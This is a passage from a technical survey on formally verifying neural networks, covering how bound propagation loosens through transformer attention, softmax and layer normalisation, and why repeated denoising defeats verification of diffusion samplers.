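Small perturbations are enough to push trained heads out of this safe region. In Ataei's measurements on GPT-2, the upper limit of the most uncertain attention weight was typically 1.3 times its lower limit when token vectors moved by 0.1% of their length. The ratio was 14 at 1% and about 190 at 2%. Ataei computed these limits from score bounds obtained by semidefinite programming, which is slower than bound propagation but avoids the McCormick planes. The ratios therefore mostly reflect how sensitive the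 scores are, and looser score bounds would make them larger.

### The weighted sum of values

The head then computes a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where vⱼ is one entry of token j's value vector. Weights and values both depend on the perturbed input, so each term needs another pair of McCormick planes. For one output entry, the gap between the upper and lower planes can reach the sum, over all tokens, of the weight's width times the value's width.

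Suppose that in the vision transformer with 197 tokens, all the scores of one query share the same interval and all the values lie in the same interval of width 1. The true output is a weighted average of these values, so it can't vary by more than 1. If the score intervals have width 0.08, the widths of the weight intervals add up to 0.16, and the gap is at most 0.16. If the score intervals have width 8, each weight can be anywhere from almost 0 to 0.94. The widths of the weight intervals then add up to 185, and the gap can be as large as 185.

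Much of this error arises because the relaxation ignores the fact that the weights add up to one, so one weight can rise only if others fall. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10 and each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. The output is exactly 10 for any valid pair of weights, but interval propagation gives a range from 2.4 to 17.6 because it allows both weights to be small or large at once. Wei and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues did not use the constraint that the weights add up to one, and that later work on transformers did.

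Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, criticise verifiers for relaxing softmax without considering the values that come after it. They prove that, when the values are fixed and each score has its own interval, the output reaches its maximum with every score at an endpoint of its interval. Ataei notes that sorting the tokens by value is enough to find this maximum. An exact bound on softmax is therefore easy to compute when the scores vary independently and the values are fixed.

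A token's score and value do not vary independently, because the same token determines both its key and its value. A perturbation may raise a token's score while lowering its value. A bound that handles the two separately then combines the highest score with the highest value, which no input produces. Ataei constructs a two-token head where this happens and proves that no method can avoid the error if it knows only the ranges of the scores and values. The error shrinks only in proportion to the perturbation radius, so the bound overestimates the output by roughly the same fraction of the output's range however small the perturbation is.

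### The residual connection and layer normalisation

The residual connection adds the block's input x to the attention output g(x). Addition is linear, so linear bound propagation loses nothing at this step. For example, if g(x) were −x/2, the two terms would combine to exactly x/2. Interval propagation adds the widths of the two intervals instead. For x between −1 and 1, it gives an interval of width 3, while the true width is 1.

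The residual addition causes no error itself, but it carries forward all the uncertainty in x, including the error from relaxations in earlier blocks. The output therefore contains both this uncertainty and the new error from attention.

Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean μ of each token's vector and divides by the standard deviation

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²)/d + c ),

where c is a small constant, often 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. The subtraction is linear. The squares, the root, the reciprocal and the final multiplication all need relaxations.

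The squares cause the worst loss. If xᵢ − μ can be either positive or negative, its square can be zero, and the best linear lower bound that never goes below zero is the constant zero. A large perturbation makes this true of many entries at once. The entries cannot all equal the mean unless the vector is constant, but the relaxation handles each entry separately. If the range of xᵢ − μ includes zero for every entry, the lower bound on the variance is zero, and the lower bound on σ is √c, or about 0.003. The upper bound on 1/σ is then 316.

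In an ordinary run, layer normalisation keeps values small. No entry of a vector of 768 numbers can lie more than √767 ≈ 27.7 standard deviations from the mean. Relaxing each step of the normalisation separately loses this limit, so layer normalisation can multiply the errors of earlier layers by hundreds instead of containing them.

Ataei calculates how loose the bound becomes for a perturbation within a ball of radius ρ, which limits the sum of the squared changes to ρ². The part of the variance that is quadratic in the perturbation is at most ρ²/d. A relaxation that bounds one coordinate at a time has to allow for every coordinate using nearly all of ρ² at once, so its bound is (d − 1)ρ²/d. For GPT-2 small, with d = 768, this is 767 times too large. Like the gap at the centre of the McCormick planes, this error does not depend on the slopes, so α-CROWN cannot reduce it by optimising them.

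Shi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the division, which makes layer normalisation a linear operation. On one-block classifiers for Yelp reviews, accuracy was 91.5% without the division and 91.7% with it. The average certified radius for a change to one word's vector, measured by Euclidean length, was 0.483 without the division and 0.019 with it.

This comparison understates the effect, because the word vectors of the two networks have different scales. On average, the nearest word that changed the predicted label was 1.0 away in the network without the division and 15.4 away in the standard network. With the division, the certified radius fell from 48% of this distance to about 0.1%. In networks with two blocks, it fell from 14% to less than 0.02%.

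The verifier then relaxes the fully connected part of the block one neuron at a time, as in an ordinary network, but over ranges that attention and normalisation have already widened.

### How widths compound over blocks

The outputs of one block are the inputs of the next, and the error of a product grows with the square of its input widths. A simple rule gives an idea of what this does over several blocks. Suppose that each block turns an input width w into

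2w + 8w².

The first term stands for the residual connection plus a linear part of the same size, and the second for the gap of a query-key product with 64 dimensions. This is an illustration and not a model of any trained network. Starting from a width of 0.01, the widths after successive blocks are

0.021, 0.045, 0.11, 0.30, 1.3, 17 and 2,400.

With the linear term alone, the width after seven blocks would be 1.28. The squared term hardly matters for the first few blocks, but it exceeds the linear term once the width passes ¼, and from then on each block roughly squares the width. A verifier can slow this growth by capping every attention weight at 1, so that wide scores cannot produce arbitrarily wide weights. However, the weighted sum can still multiply the width of the values by almost the number of tokens, as in the example with 197 tokens.

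This pattern also explains why a small reduction in the perturbation radius can make a vacuous bound useful. If the starting width is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the width after seven blocks is about 0.22, less than a ten-thousandth of the earlier result.

Ataei measured how much tightness is lost across a single GPT-2 block when one token's input vector can move within a radius of 0.05% to 0.2% of its length. The quantity to bound was the nonlinear part of the block's effect on a head in the next block, which remains after subtracting the best linear approximation at the unperturbed input. Bounding each operation separately adds up the largest nonlinear error of every operation, even if no single input produces them all. Ataei calculated that this sum would typically be 140 times the true maximum, with a range from 33 to 722. At radii up to 0.1%, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times the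 calculated sums.

Two causes contribute roughly equally to the factor of 140. The operations reach their worst cases in different directions of the input, which accounts for a factor of about 11. The rest, a factor of about 14, comes from errors of opposite sign that could cancel and from products of two quantities that do not peak together. Most of the total comes from the activation function in the fully connected part and from the products of weights and values.

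These figures apply only to the nonlinear part of the block's effect. At very small radii the linear part is much larger, and CROWN handles it well, so the overall bound may be reasonably tight after one block. But the nonlinear part grows with the square of the width, and a second block starts from the widened ranges of the first.

### The first verifier for transformers

Shi and colleagues published the first verifier for transformers in 2020, and their results show how quickly the bounds loosen with depth. Earlier verifiers for recurrent networks used gradient descent to find the planes that bound each product. Transformers contain far too many products for this, so Shi and colleagues derived the closed formulas above, which take a small, fixed number of operations per product. They reduced computation further by combining forward and backward passes.

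Shi and colleagues tested networks with one, two or three blocks, four heads, token vectors of 256 numbers and a fully connected part with 512 neurons. Each network classified a sentence as positive or negative. They trained all the networks from scratch and left out large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too difficult to verify tightly.

The table gives their average results on Yelp for a change to one word's vector, where the size of the change is its Euclidean length. All three networks are about 91.5% accurate.

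| Blocks | Distance to the nearest word that changes the label | Certified radius, linear bounds | Certified radius, interval propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With interval propagation, the second block reduces the certified radius by a factor of about 1,400, and the third by a further factor of about 300. With linear bounds the radius shrinks much less, but it still falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word. On SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, it falls from 69% to 29%. The distance itself hardly changes with depth, which suggests that most of the decline comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks.

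The evidence for this is incomplete. Shi and colleagues found the distances by trying every word in the vocabulary, but the certified radius has to cover all vectors, including those that match no word. A vector that changes the label could therefore be closer than the nearest word that does, and the bounds would then be tighter than the percentages suggest. The averages also come from only ten sentences per dataset, none longer than 32 tokens.

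*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) lists only two earlier lines of work on verifying transformers, both on sentiment classification. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021) introduced the second, a verifier called DeepT. It replaces the linear bounds and their two kinds of pass with zonotopes, sets whose coordinates share sources of uncertainty and so remain correlated. Its reported average certified radii are 28 times as large as the best previous ones.

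Other parts of the 2020 method also have newer alternatives. For the query-key product, Liu and colleagues combine both McCormick planes on each side. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed planes with adjustable ones, whose advantage grows with network depth. The auto_LiRPA library now bounds softmax as a single operation, using the formulas of Wei and colleagues, and automatically derives the forward and backward passes that Shi and colleagues worked out by hand. Liu and colleagues still used the original verifier as their baseline in 2026.

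The treatment of layer normalisation has changed least. The transformers in the 2026 competition use batch normalisation, which avoids layer normalisation's division by the standard deviation of each input, as the 2020 networks did. A proof about such a network does not apply to a standard transformer that keeps the division.

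## Tighter bounds for transformers and the sizes they reach

Work since 2020 has tightened the bounds of Shi and colleagues in three places: the products of queries and keys, the softmax, and the correlations between values that depend on the same input. Most of the networks in this section lack layer normalisation or use a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### Values that share their uncertainty

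DeepT, the verifier that Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, writes each value in the network as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = c + a₁ε₁ + … + aₘεₘ, where each εᵢ lies between −1 and 1.

A set of values in this form is a zonotope. Values that contain the same symbol vary together, so additions and linear maps lose no precision. A nonlinear operation adds a new symbol to cover its error. DeepT can also limit a group of symbols jointly, for example by bounding the sum of their squares, so it can describe a ball around a word's vector as well as a box.

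Shared symbols help most with products. For example, if a query entry x = 1 + ε/2 and a key entry y = 1 − ε/2 depend on the same input, their product is 1 − ε²/4. Since ε² lies between 0 and 1, a zonotope can give the exact range, [0.75, 1]. Interval propagation gives [0.25, 2.25], and the planes that Shi and colleagues chose give [0.75, 1.75].

This more accurate rule takes about m² steps for m symbols, because it examines a term for every pair of symbols in the product. A faster rule multiplies the total widths of the two factors, which gives [0.75, 1.25] in the example.

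The symbols also take up memory, because every relaxed operation adds more. Suppose each attention score in the first block of the 197-token vision transformer adds one symbol. Once the second block has mixed the tokens, each of the 151,296 values can depend on all 465,708 symbols. The symbols' coefficients then take up 282 GB, the same as the coefficient matrix for the scores in a backward pass.

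DeepT therefore reduces the number of symbols as it moves through the network. It keeps those with large coefficients and merges the rest into one private symbol for each value. This widens later bounds, because private symbols can't cancel each other. If x contains 0.1ε and y contains −0.1ε, the two terms cancel in x + y. After the merge, they instead widen the bounds on x + y by 0.2 on each side.

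Published comparisons of DeepT with Shi and colleagues' 2020 method seem to conflict. DeepT's reported radii are on average 28 times the best previous ones, but Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is faster than backward propagation without verifying more. The comparisons may have used different baselines, since Shi and colleagues had both a fully backward method and a faster combined one.

### Adjustable planes for products

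Instead of the fixed McCormick planes of Shi and colleagues, Huang and colleagues blend the two planes available on each side. Every blend leaves the same average gap to the true product, so the verifier can choose the blend that suits the property. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the lower planes are

xy ≥ α(x + y) − 1, for any α between −1 and 1.

The two ends of this range are the original McCormick planes. At α = 0, the plane is flat and gives the true minimum over the box, −1. At α = 1, it is exact wherever x or y equals 1. Gradient search adjusts α for each product, as α-CROWN does for ReLU slopes.

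Huang and colleagues also tried a curved lower bound, which on this box is ½(x + y)² − 1. Its average gap is a third smaller than that of any plane. But the backward pass can propagate only linear functions, so the verifier has to replace the curve with one of its tangent planes. The tangent with slope α is α(x + y) − 1 − α²/2, which is never above the blend with the same slope. Tangents steeper than any blend lie below one of the original McCormick planes throughout the box. So no tangent plane is tighter than the best blend, and in the experiments the blends certified a larger average radius in every setting.

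Blending improved only modestly on the fixed planes. It raised the average certified radius of a three-block network from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp reviews and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST, where the radius is the Euclidean length of a change to one word's vector. With one block, the SST radius rose by only 0.5%. A single query on a three-block network took up to 100 seconds with blending and up to 21 with the fixed planes, and finding a radius took about 15 queries.

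Liu and colleagues arrive at the same blends by a different route. The lower of two upper planes U₁ and U₂ is always a valid upper bound, and it equals

U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

This is not linear, but verifiers can already relax ReLU. Replacing the ReLU with a linear lower bound of slope α gives (1 − α)U₁ + αU₂. Any method for choosing ReLU slopes can therefore be used to choose the weights on U₁ and U₂.

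Liu and colleagues tested two such methods. The faster one picks a single plane for each product, depending on whether the range of U₁ − U₂ extends further above or below zero. This range must account for the correlation between query and key. If the verifier uses only their separate intervals, the range always extends equally far above and below zero. The slower method optimises every α by gradient search.

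On six-block networks, the faster method certified radii up to 1.8 times those of the 2020 method, and the slower one up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained language model with four blocks, the highest ratio was about 2.7. These are best cases on individual sentences, so they are not comparable with the averages of Huang and colleagues. Depth also affects the comparison, because the advantage grows with the number of blocks and Huang and colleagues tested at most three.

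The faster method took 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the 2020 method, and the slower one took 34 to 97 times as long. For a six-block network on SST, the slower method raised the average time from 11 seconds to 974. Some of this extra time may be avoidable. In one example, the search started from random blends and needed about 600 iterations to do better than the fixed planes. Liu and colleagues suggest starting from the fixed planes instead.

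Adjustable planes also need memory. One block of the 197-token vision transformer computes about 30 million products for its attention scores. Storing one parameter for each product's lower plane and one for its upper plane takes 238 MB, and a verifier that optimises them separately for each margin needs that much per margin.

### Closer bounds on softmax

Wei and colleagues replace the straight lines around softmax with curves. With two tokens, the first attention weight is 1/(1 + exp(t)), where t is the second score minus the first. Suppose that t lies between −2 and 2. At t = 0 the true weight is 0.5, and their formulas give these bounds at that point:

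| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds on the exponential and the reciprocal | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Curved bounds on the same two steps | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Curved bounds through the logarithm of softmax | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The method in the last row bounds the logarithm of the attention weight, then exponentiates those bounds. Its upper bound is provably the tightest of the three for any number of tokens. Its lower bound is provably the tightest for two tokens and usually the tightest for more.

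Convex optimisation programs can use the curves directly, but linear bound propagation needs a tangent plane to each curve. The tangent is exact where it touches the curve and looser elsewhere. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) used such tangents to verify vision transformers that read text in photographs.

Both DeepT and STR-Cert use the fact that the attention weights add up to one. STR-Cert takes the weight with the widest interval and replaces it with one minus the sum of the others. If two tokens both have the value 10, the second weight becomes 1 − a₁, and the output is 10a₁ + 10(1 − a₁) = 10, the correct value.

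The substitution discards the replaced weight's own interval. If three weights each lie between 0.1 and 0.6, for example, the intervals of the other two only restrict the replaced weight to between −0.2 and 0.8. This could loosen the final bound, but Shao and colleagues never saw it reduce the share of images certified.

GaLileo (2024) derives linear bounds directly for functions of several variables, including softmax. Its code is not public, so Rezazadeh and Davoodi wrote their own version for comparison. On synthetic problems with four tokens, their version certified 16.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for the curved bounds of Wei and colleagues, but it was much slower.

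### Vertex-Softmax

All of these methods bound the attention weights before taking account of what the network does with them. When a backward pass reaches softmax, however, it already has a coefficient cⱼ for each weight, and all it needs is the minimum of

R = (c₁y₁ + … + cₙyₙ) / (y₁ + … + yₙ), where yⱼ = exp(sⱼ).

Rezazadeh and Davoodi solve this problem exactly for the case where each score yⱼ has its own interval [Lⱼ, Uⱼ]. Their method, Vertex-Softmax, relies on two theorems.

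The vertex theorem states that R reaches its minimum with every score at an end of its interval. To see why, hold all the scores fixed except one. R then has the form

(cᵢyᵢ + A) / (yᵢ + D),

where A and D are fixed sums over the other tokens. The sign of its derivative is the sign of cᵢD − A, which does not depend on yᵢ. Moving yᵢ to one of its two ends therefore never increases R, and the same argument applies to each of the other scores in turn.

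This leaves 2ⁿ combinations of endpoints. The threshold theorem reduces them to n + 1. Let ρ be the minimum of R. Since R is at least ρ everywhere, the sum

(c₁ − ρ)y₁ + … + (cₙ − ρ)yₙ

is never negative, and it is zero at the minimum. The point that minimises R therefore also minimises this sum, whose terms can be minimised one at a time. A token with cⱼ below ρ takes its highest score, and a token with cⱼ above ρ takes its lowest. If cⱼ equals ρ, the score makes no difference.

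The algorithm doesn't need the value of ρ. It sorts the tokens by coefficient, gives the first m tokens their highest scores and the others their lowest, and computes R for every m from 0 to n. With running totals, each value of R takes one division. Sorting is the slowest step, so the whole calculation takes O(n log n) time.

Take three tokens with coefficients −1, 0 and 1 and all scores between −1 and 1. Each yⱼ then lies between 0.368 and 2.718, and there are four candidates:

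| Tokens with their highest score | R |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The first | −0.680 |
| The first and second | −0.405 |
| All three | 0 |

The exact minimum is −0.680. Bounding the attention weights separately places each between 0.063 and 0.787, which gives a lower bound of −0.787 + 0.063 = −0.724. No scores produce this combination, because when the first weight is 0.787, the third is 0.106. Requiring the weights to add up to one does not rule out this combination, since a second weight of 0.150 would satisfy that condition.

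Rezazadeh and Davoodi built the method into a verifier called Vertex-CROWN, which gets the score intervals from CROWN. They first tested it on MNIST handwritten-digit classifiers with one attention layer. Each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε. The table gives the share of correctly classified images that each verifier certified.

| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
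|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The gain is largest when the scores vary enough to make ordinary softmax bounds loose but not so much that even the exact minimum is negative. Telling the digits 0 and 1 apart is easy, with large margins. With ten digits, the verifier has to prove that all nine margins are positive, so the smallest one decides the outcome.

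The gain is smaller for a complete block, which adds a residual connection and a fully connected part. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the certified share of all test images rose from 5.6% to 14.0% at ε = 0.02, but only from 45.6% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01. These results use the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds for each margin. On a comparable MNIST block, computing both took 1.13 seconds per image instead of 0.11. Almost all the extra time went into bounding the scores, the values and the rest of the network, while the sorting step took about 0.0002 seconds.

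On synthetic attention problems, the certified share fell from 18.0% with four tokens to 0.7% with 16, and was zero from 32 tokens on. The smallest margin found by an attack shrank from an average of 0.25 with four tokens to 0.01 with 128, which left little to certify. Over the same range, the gap between that margin and the certified bound grew only from 0.46 to 0.54, so the bounds did not collapse with longer inputs.

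### The limit of score intervals

No method that uses only the coefficients and the separate score intervals can improve on Vertex-Softmax. R reaches its minimum at a combination of scores that these intervals allow. A sound method has to cover every allowed combination, so its lower bound can't be higher than that minimum. In the example with three tokens, no such method can prove a lower bound above −0.680.

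A verifier can compute a tighter bound if it tracks how the scores depend on each other. Suppose that in the same example all three scores always equal the same number t, which varies between −1 and 1. Each attention weight is then exactly one third, and R is always 0. Each score's interval is unchanged, so Vertex-Softmax still returns −0.680. That bound is exact for the box of scores, but the network cannot produce most of the score combinations in the box.

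The values loosen the bound in a similar way, because Vertex-CROWN fixes each token's value at its lowest possible contribution before minimising over the scores, and so ignores the link between values and scores. It also minimises separately for each query and adds up the results, even if no single input produces all of these minima.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured these losses on tiny networks, where they could search a dense grid of inputs. In a network with a single query, the bound was 0.205 below the lowest output on the grid, with 0.048 of the gap due to separate score intervals and 0.157 due to fixing the values in advance. With two queries and a residual connection, the total gap was 0.379, of which 0.151 came from minimising each query separately. A better softmax formula can't recover most of the loss in networks like these.

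α-CROWN retains some of these correlations because it optimises slopes through the whole network. On an attention block with several heads and a residual connection, it certified 41.0% of cases at ε = 0.03, compared with 33.7% for Vertex-CROWN. At ε = 0.05 the order reversed, with 6.7% for α-CROWN and 16.3% for Vertex-CROWN. At the larger radius, the loose softmax relaxation apparently cost α-CROWN more than it gained from the correlations.

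### Splitting and exact encodings

Branch and bound can recover lost correlations, because each subproblem covers a smaller range of inputs or internal values. GenBaB extends it beyond ReLU, which splits naturally at zero, to functions such as the exponential that have no natural splitting point.

The choice of split point greatly affects the error. For a score between 0 and 8, the chord above the exponential is up to 1,834 too high. Splitting the range at 4 reduces the maximum error to 22 in the lower half, but only to 1,221 in the upper half. Splitting at 6 gives maximum errors of 216 below the split and 611 above it. GenBaB optimises the split points in advance and looks them up during verification.

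Halving the range of one factor in a product halves the smallest possible gap between the bounding planes at the centre of the box. But an attention score with a head dimension of 64 contains 64 products, so halving the range of every entry of a single query, in every combination, would create 2⁶⁴ subproblems. Branch and bound therefore has to find a few splits that tighten the bounds substantially, which is hard because attention often spreads the error over many small terms.

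Rezazadeh and Davoodi gave α,β-CROWN's branch and bound 600 seconds per case on synthetic attention blocks with only four tokens. In one setting, with token vectors of 32 numbers and ε = 0.03, it proved 7 of 24 cases, returned "unknown" for 15 and failed with an error on 2, taking 395 seconds on average. Vertex-CROWN proved 12 of the same cases in 0.04 seconds each. On these blocks, using a tighter relaxation helped more than splitting for up to ten minutes with a looser one, though a verifier could combine the two.

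Exact encodings describe the network with equations and inequalities, without relaxations. A solver then either proves the property or finds a counterexample. *Are Transformers More Robust?* does this for attention, but replaces softmax with sparsemax. Sparsemax subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to one. Because sparsemax is piecewise linear, integer variables can encode which weights are zero, while quadratic constraints describe the products in attention.

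The number of possible sets of nonzero weights roughly doubles with each additional token, and the solver may have to consider many of them. Exact methods have therefore worked only on small networks. A proof for a sparsemax network does not apply to one that uses softmax.

### The largest verified transformers

The table lists some of the largest transformers with published proofs, and two smaller ones for comparison. The parameter counts for the sentence classifiers and the digit classifier are calculated from the published dimensions and include only the weights inside the transformer blocks.

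| Network | Parameters | Tokens | What may change | Radius | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-block sentence classifier (Liu and colleagues) | 9.4 million | One sentence | One word's vector | Largest provable | Up to 3.6 times the 2020 method's radius |
| TinyBERT, four blocks (Liu and colleagues) | 4.6 million | One sentence | One word's vector | Largest provable | Up to about 2.7 times the 2020 method's radius |
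| Three-block sentence classifier (Huang and colleagues) | 1.6 million | One sentence | One word's vector | 0.14 on Yelp, 0.28 on SST | Average radius certified |
| Five-block text reader (Shao and colleagues) | 700,000 | About 80 patches | Every pixel | 0.01 | 11.5% to 41.5% of images certified, depending on the dataset |
| Image classifiers in the 2026 competition | 68,000 to 76,000 | 4 or 16 patches | Every pixel | 1/255 | Varies by tool |
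| One-block digit classifier (Rezazadeh and Davoodi) | 8,000 | 16 patches | Every pixel | 0.02 | 14.3% of correctly classified images certified |

The largest networks in the table are verified for the narrowest property, in which only one word changes, although that change affects every token from the second block on. Liu and colleagues also note that a small ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. A proof that covers infinitely many vectors may therefore apply to very few sentences that a person could write.

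The text reader is smaller, but the property verified for it allows changes to the whole image. Shao and colleagues trained it on images altered by an attack, which makes certification easier but reduces accuracy if the attack is too strong. Verification took an average of 14 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.005, the certified share was between 41% and 74.5%. The share was lower for deeper networks. On the dataset with the best results, at a radius of 0.01, it fell from 43% with four blocks to 28.5% with six. Shao and colleagues left out the pre-trained versions of the network, which were too large to verify.

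Mistral Large 4, an open-weight language model from October 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters. That is roughly 100,000 times as many as the six-block sentence classifier, 1.4 million times as many as the text reader and more than 13 million times as many as the competition's networks. Every result in the table comes from a network smaller than GPT-2 small. Ataei bounded individual heads and single blocks of GPT-2 small, but not the whole model.

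The parameter ratio doesn't account for input length. The coefficient matrix for attention scores grows with the cube of the number of tokens, so going from 32 tokens to 1,000 makes it about 30,000 times as large even if the network stays the same. Language models also have many more blocks than the networks in the table.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi list several other kinds of guarantee that researchers have turned to for models of this size. Erase-and-Check certifies a safety filter around a language model against adversarial text of limited length. Other methods give statistical guarantees for prompts drawn from a given distribution, and runtime monitors enforce explicit rules on an agent's actions. These methods can handle large models because they do not bound the model's internal values, but none of them proves that the network itself behaves as specified for every input in a set.

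## Why repeated denoising defeats bound propagation

A diffusion model runs its whole network again at every denoising step, so the relaxation error from each run enters the next.

### The sampler as one long network

To train a diffusion model, developers take clean data x₀ and add random noise over T steps. After step t, the noisy version is

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · noise,

where αₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t rises. The network learns to estimate the noise from xₜ and t. Call this estimate e(xₜ, t).

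Sampling runs in the opposite direction. One denoising step has the form

xₜ₋₁ = aₜ·xₜ − bₜ·e(xₜ, t) + σₜ·zₜ.

The numbers aₜ, bₜ and σₜ come from a fixed schedule, and zₜ is fresh random noise. The factor aₜ is greater than 1 because it undoes the shrinking of the clean data during training.

If σₜ is 0 at every step, the last term disappears and the result depends only on the starting noise x_T. With Sₜ(x) = aₜ·x − bₜ·e(x, t), the whole sampler is

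x₀ = S₁(S₂(… S_T(x_T) …)).

Repeated denoising runs T copies of one network in sequence, joined by scaling and subtraction. The copies share their weights, so the weights take up no more memory than those of a single copy. But the ranges inside the network differ from step to step, so the verifier needs separate intermediate bounds for each copy. The running time of the recursive method grows with the square of the depth, so six denoising steps take about 36 times as long as one, and 50 steps about 2,500 times as long.

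### Removing the random noise

The original sampler, DDPM, draws new noise zₜ from a normal distribution during sampling. This noise can be arbitrarily large, so no finite bound on the output covers every possible draw.

A verifier could restrict each draw to the range from −3 to 3, which contains a single draw with probability 99.7%. But sampling a planned route of 34 numbers in six steps requires 204 draws, and the probability that all of them fall within the range is only 58%. For a 32 × 32 colour image sampled in 50 steps, the range would have to extend from −5.4 to 5.4 to contain every draw with probability 99%. Each draw would also give the verifier another uncertain input.

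Setting σₜ to 0 avoids these problems and gives the DDIM sampler, which was introduced to speed up sampling. A model trained for DDPM can use DDIM without retraining, because both samplers share the same training loss. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, use DDIM to make verification feasible, but note that it greatly reduces sample variance. A proof about the DDIM sampler does not carry over to DDPM, even if the weights are identical.

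*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes random inputs in a related setting, where a generator replaces the camera in a simulated control loop. The generator is often a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a random vector into an image in a single pass. The random vector widens the bounds on the image, and the error accumulates each time the loop repeats.

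### How the widths grow

The scaling and subtraction in each step already cause trouble for interval propagation. Take a single number x, let a = 1.1, and suppose that the network's contribution is exactly 0.4x. Then

x′ = 1.1x − 0.4x = 0.7x.

The true width shrinks by a factor of 0.7 per step. Interval propagation treats the two terms as independent and adds their widths, so its result grows by a factor of 1.1 + 0.4 = 1.5. For a starting width of 1, the widths are:

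| Denoising steps | True width | Interval propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁸ |

The last row exaggerates the problem, because real samplers change the image less per step when they take more steps. A common schedule has 1,000 steps, and its factors aₜ multiply to 157. Interval propagation therefore widens the starting range by a factor of at least 157, even if the network's estimate never changes. If the training data follow a standard normal distribution, the ideal noise estimate is a multiple of x, so its effect on the width can also be calculated. The true width then stays almost constant over the 1,000 steps, while the computed interval grows by a factor of about 24,000.

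Linear bound propagation avoids this loss by combining 1.1x and −0.4x into 0.7x before inserting the range of x. But with more than one pixel, it has to keep the linear functions through all T copies. Bounding one step at a time avoids these long backward passes, but converting the bounds to intervals after each step loses the correlations between pixels and brings back the wrapping effect. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) describes the same trade-off for robots, where bounding many time steps at once gives tighter results than bounding them one by one but takes more computation.

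A real denoising network is not linear, so every copy also adds relaxation error. Suppose that this error grows with the square of the width, as it does for products in attention, and that each step turns a width w into

0.7w + w².

This is only an illustration, but it shows why the starting width matters so much. Below a width of 0.3, the shrinking outweighs the error, so a width of 0.2 falls to 0.07 after six steps. Above 0.3, the error is larger, and a width of 0.4 grows to 2.2 after six steps and 3.7 million after ten.

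Samplers can also widen a range. Suppose the training data contain only the values −1 and 1. A good sampler turns most negative starting noise into values near −1 and most positive noise into values near 1. A small range of noise around zero then expands to cover most of the distance between −1 and 1, and no verifier can give a narrow bound because the true range is wide.

A route planner's sampler is continuous, so a gradual change in the starting noise changes the route gradually. If some routes pass to the left of an obstacle and others to the right, all with the same start and destination, some starting noise in between must produce a route that crosses the obstacle. The property that every starting noise gives a safe route is then false, and training cannot make it true, so a verifier can only look for regions of starting noise that are safe.

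### What the denoising network adds

Many image diffusion models use a U-Net, a convolutional network that reduces the image to a lower resolution and then enlarges it again. Skip connections copy the outputs of earlier, more detailed layers to later ones. During a backward pass, the verifier must store the coefficients for these copies until it reaches the layers they came from. U-Nets usually include attention at the lower resolutions, as well as normalisation and smooth activation functions.

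Newer diffusion models often use a diffusion transformer, which splits the noisy image into patches and treats them as tokens. Every block contains the products and softmax that loosen bounds in other transformers, plus layer normalisation. The network also rescales its values according to the step number, but this adds no error because the step number is known, so the verifier can treat the scales as constants.

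The starting noise is as large as the output, which is 786,432 numbers for a 512 × 512 colour image, whereas a GAN can start from a short vector. Attention fills every row of the coefficient matrix within one denoising step, so the matrix from a step's output to its input would take 2.5 TB for each side of the bound, excluding layers inside the network. Many image models denoise a compressed version instead, for example 64 × 64 positions with four channels. That reduces the matrix to 1.1 GB, but the verifier also has to bound the decoder that turns the compressed version into pixels. In either case, there are far too many inputs to split.

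### Certified Guidance

Giacomarra and colleagues propagated linear bounds through a complete but very small diffusion sampler. Their models generate routes for vehicles rather than images. They wrote the requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens.

They did not try to prove that every route is safe, since many were not. Their method, called certified guidance, searches for boxes of starting noise in which every point gives an acceptable route, then restricts the sampler to those boxes. The procedure is:

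1. Draw a random starting noise and improve it by gradient ascent on a score that measures how well the route meets the requirement.
2. Place a box of radius 0.01 around the result.
3. Compute bounds on a value that is 1 if the route meets the requirement and 0 if it does not. If the lower bound is 1, the whole box is certified.
4. Increase the radius by 0.005 and check again, until the check fails or the box meets another one.

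The modified sampler first picks one of the certified boxes, in proportion to its probability under the original normal distribution, and then draws the starting noise from that distribution restricted to the box. Points inside the boxes keep their relative likelihood, and the network doesn't change.

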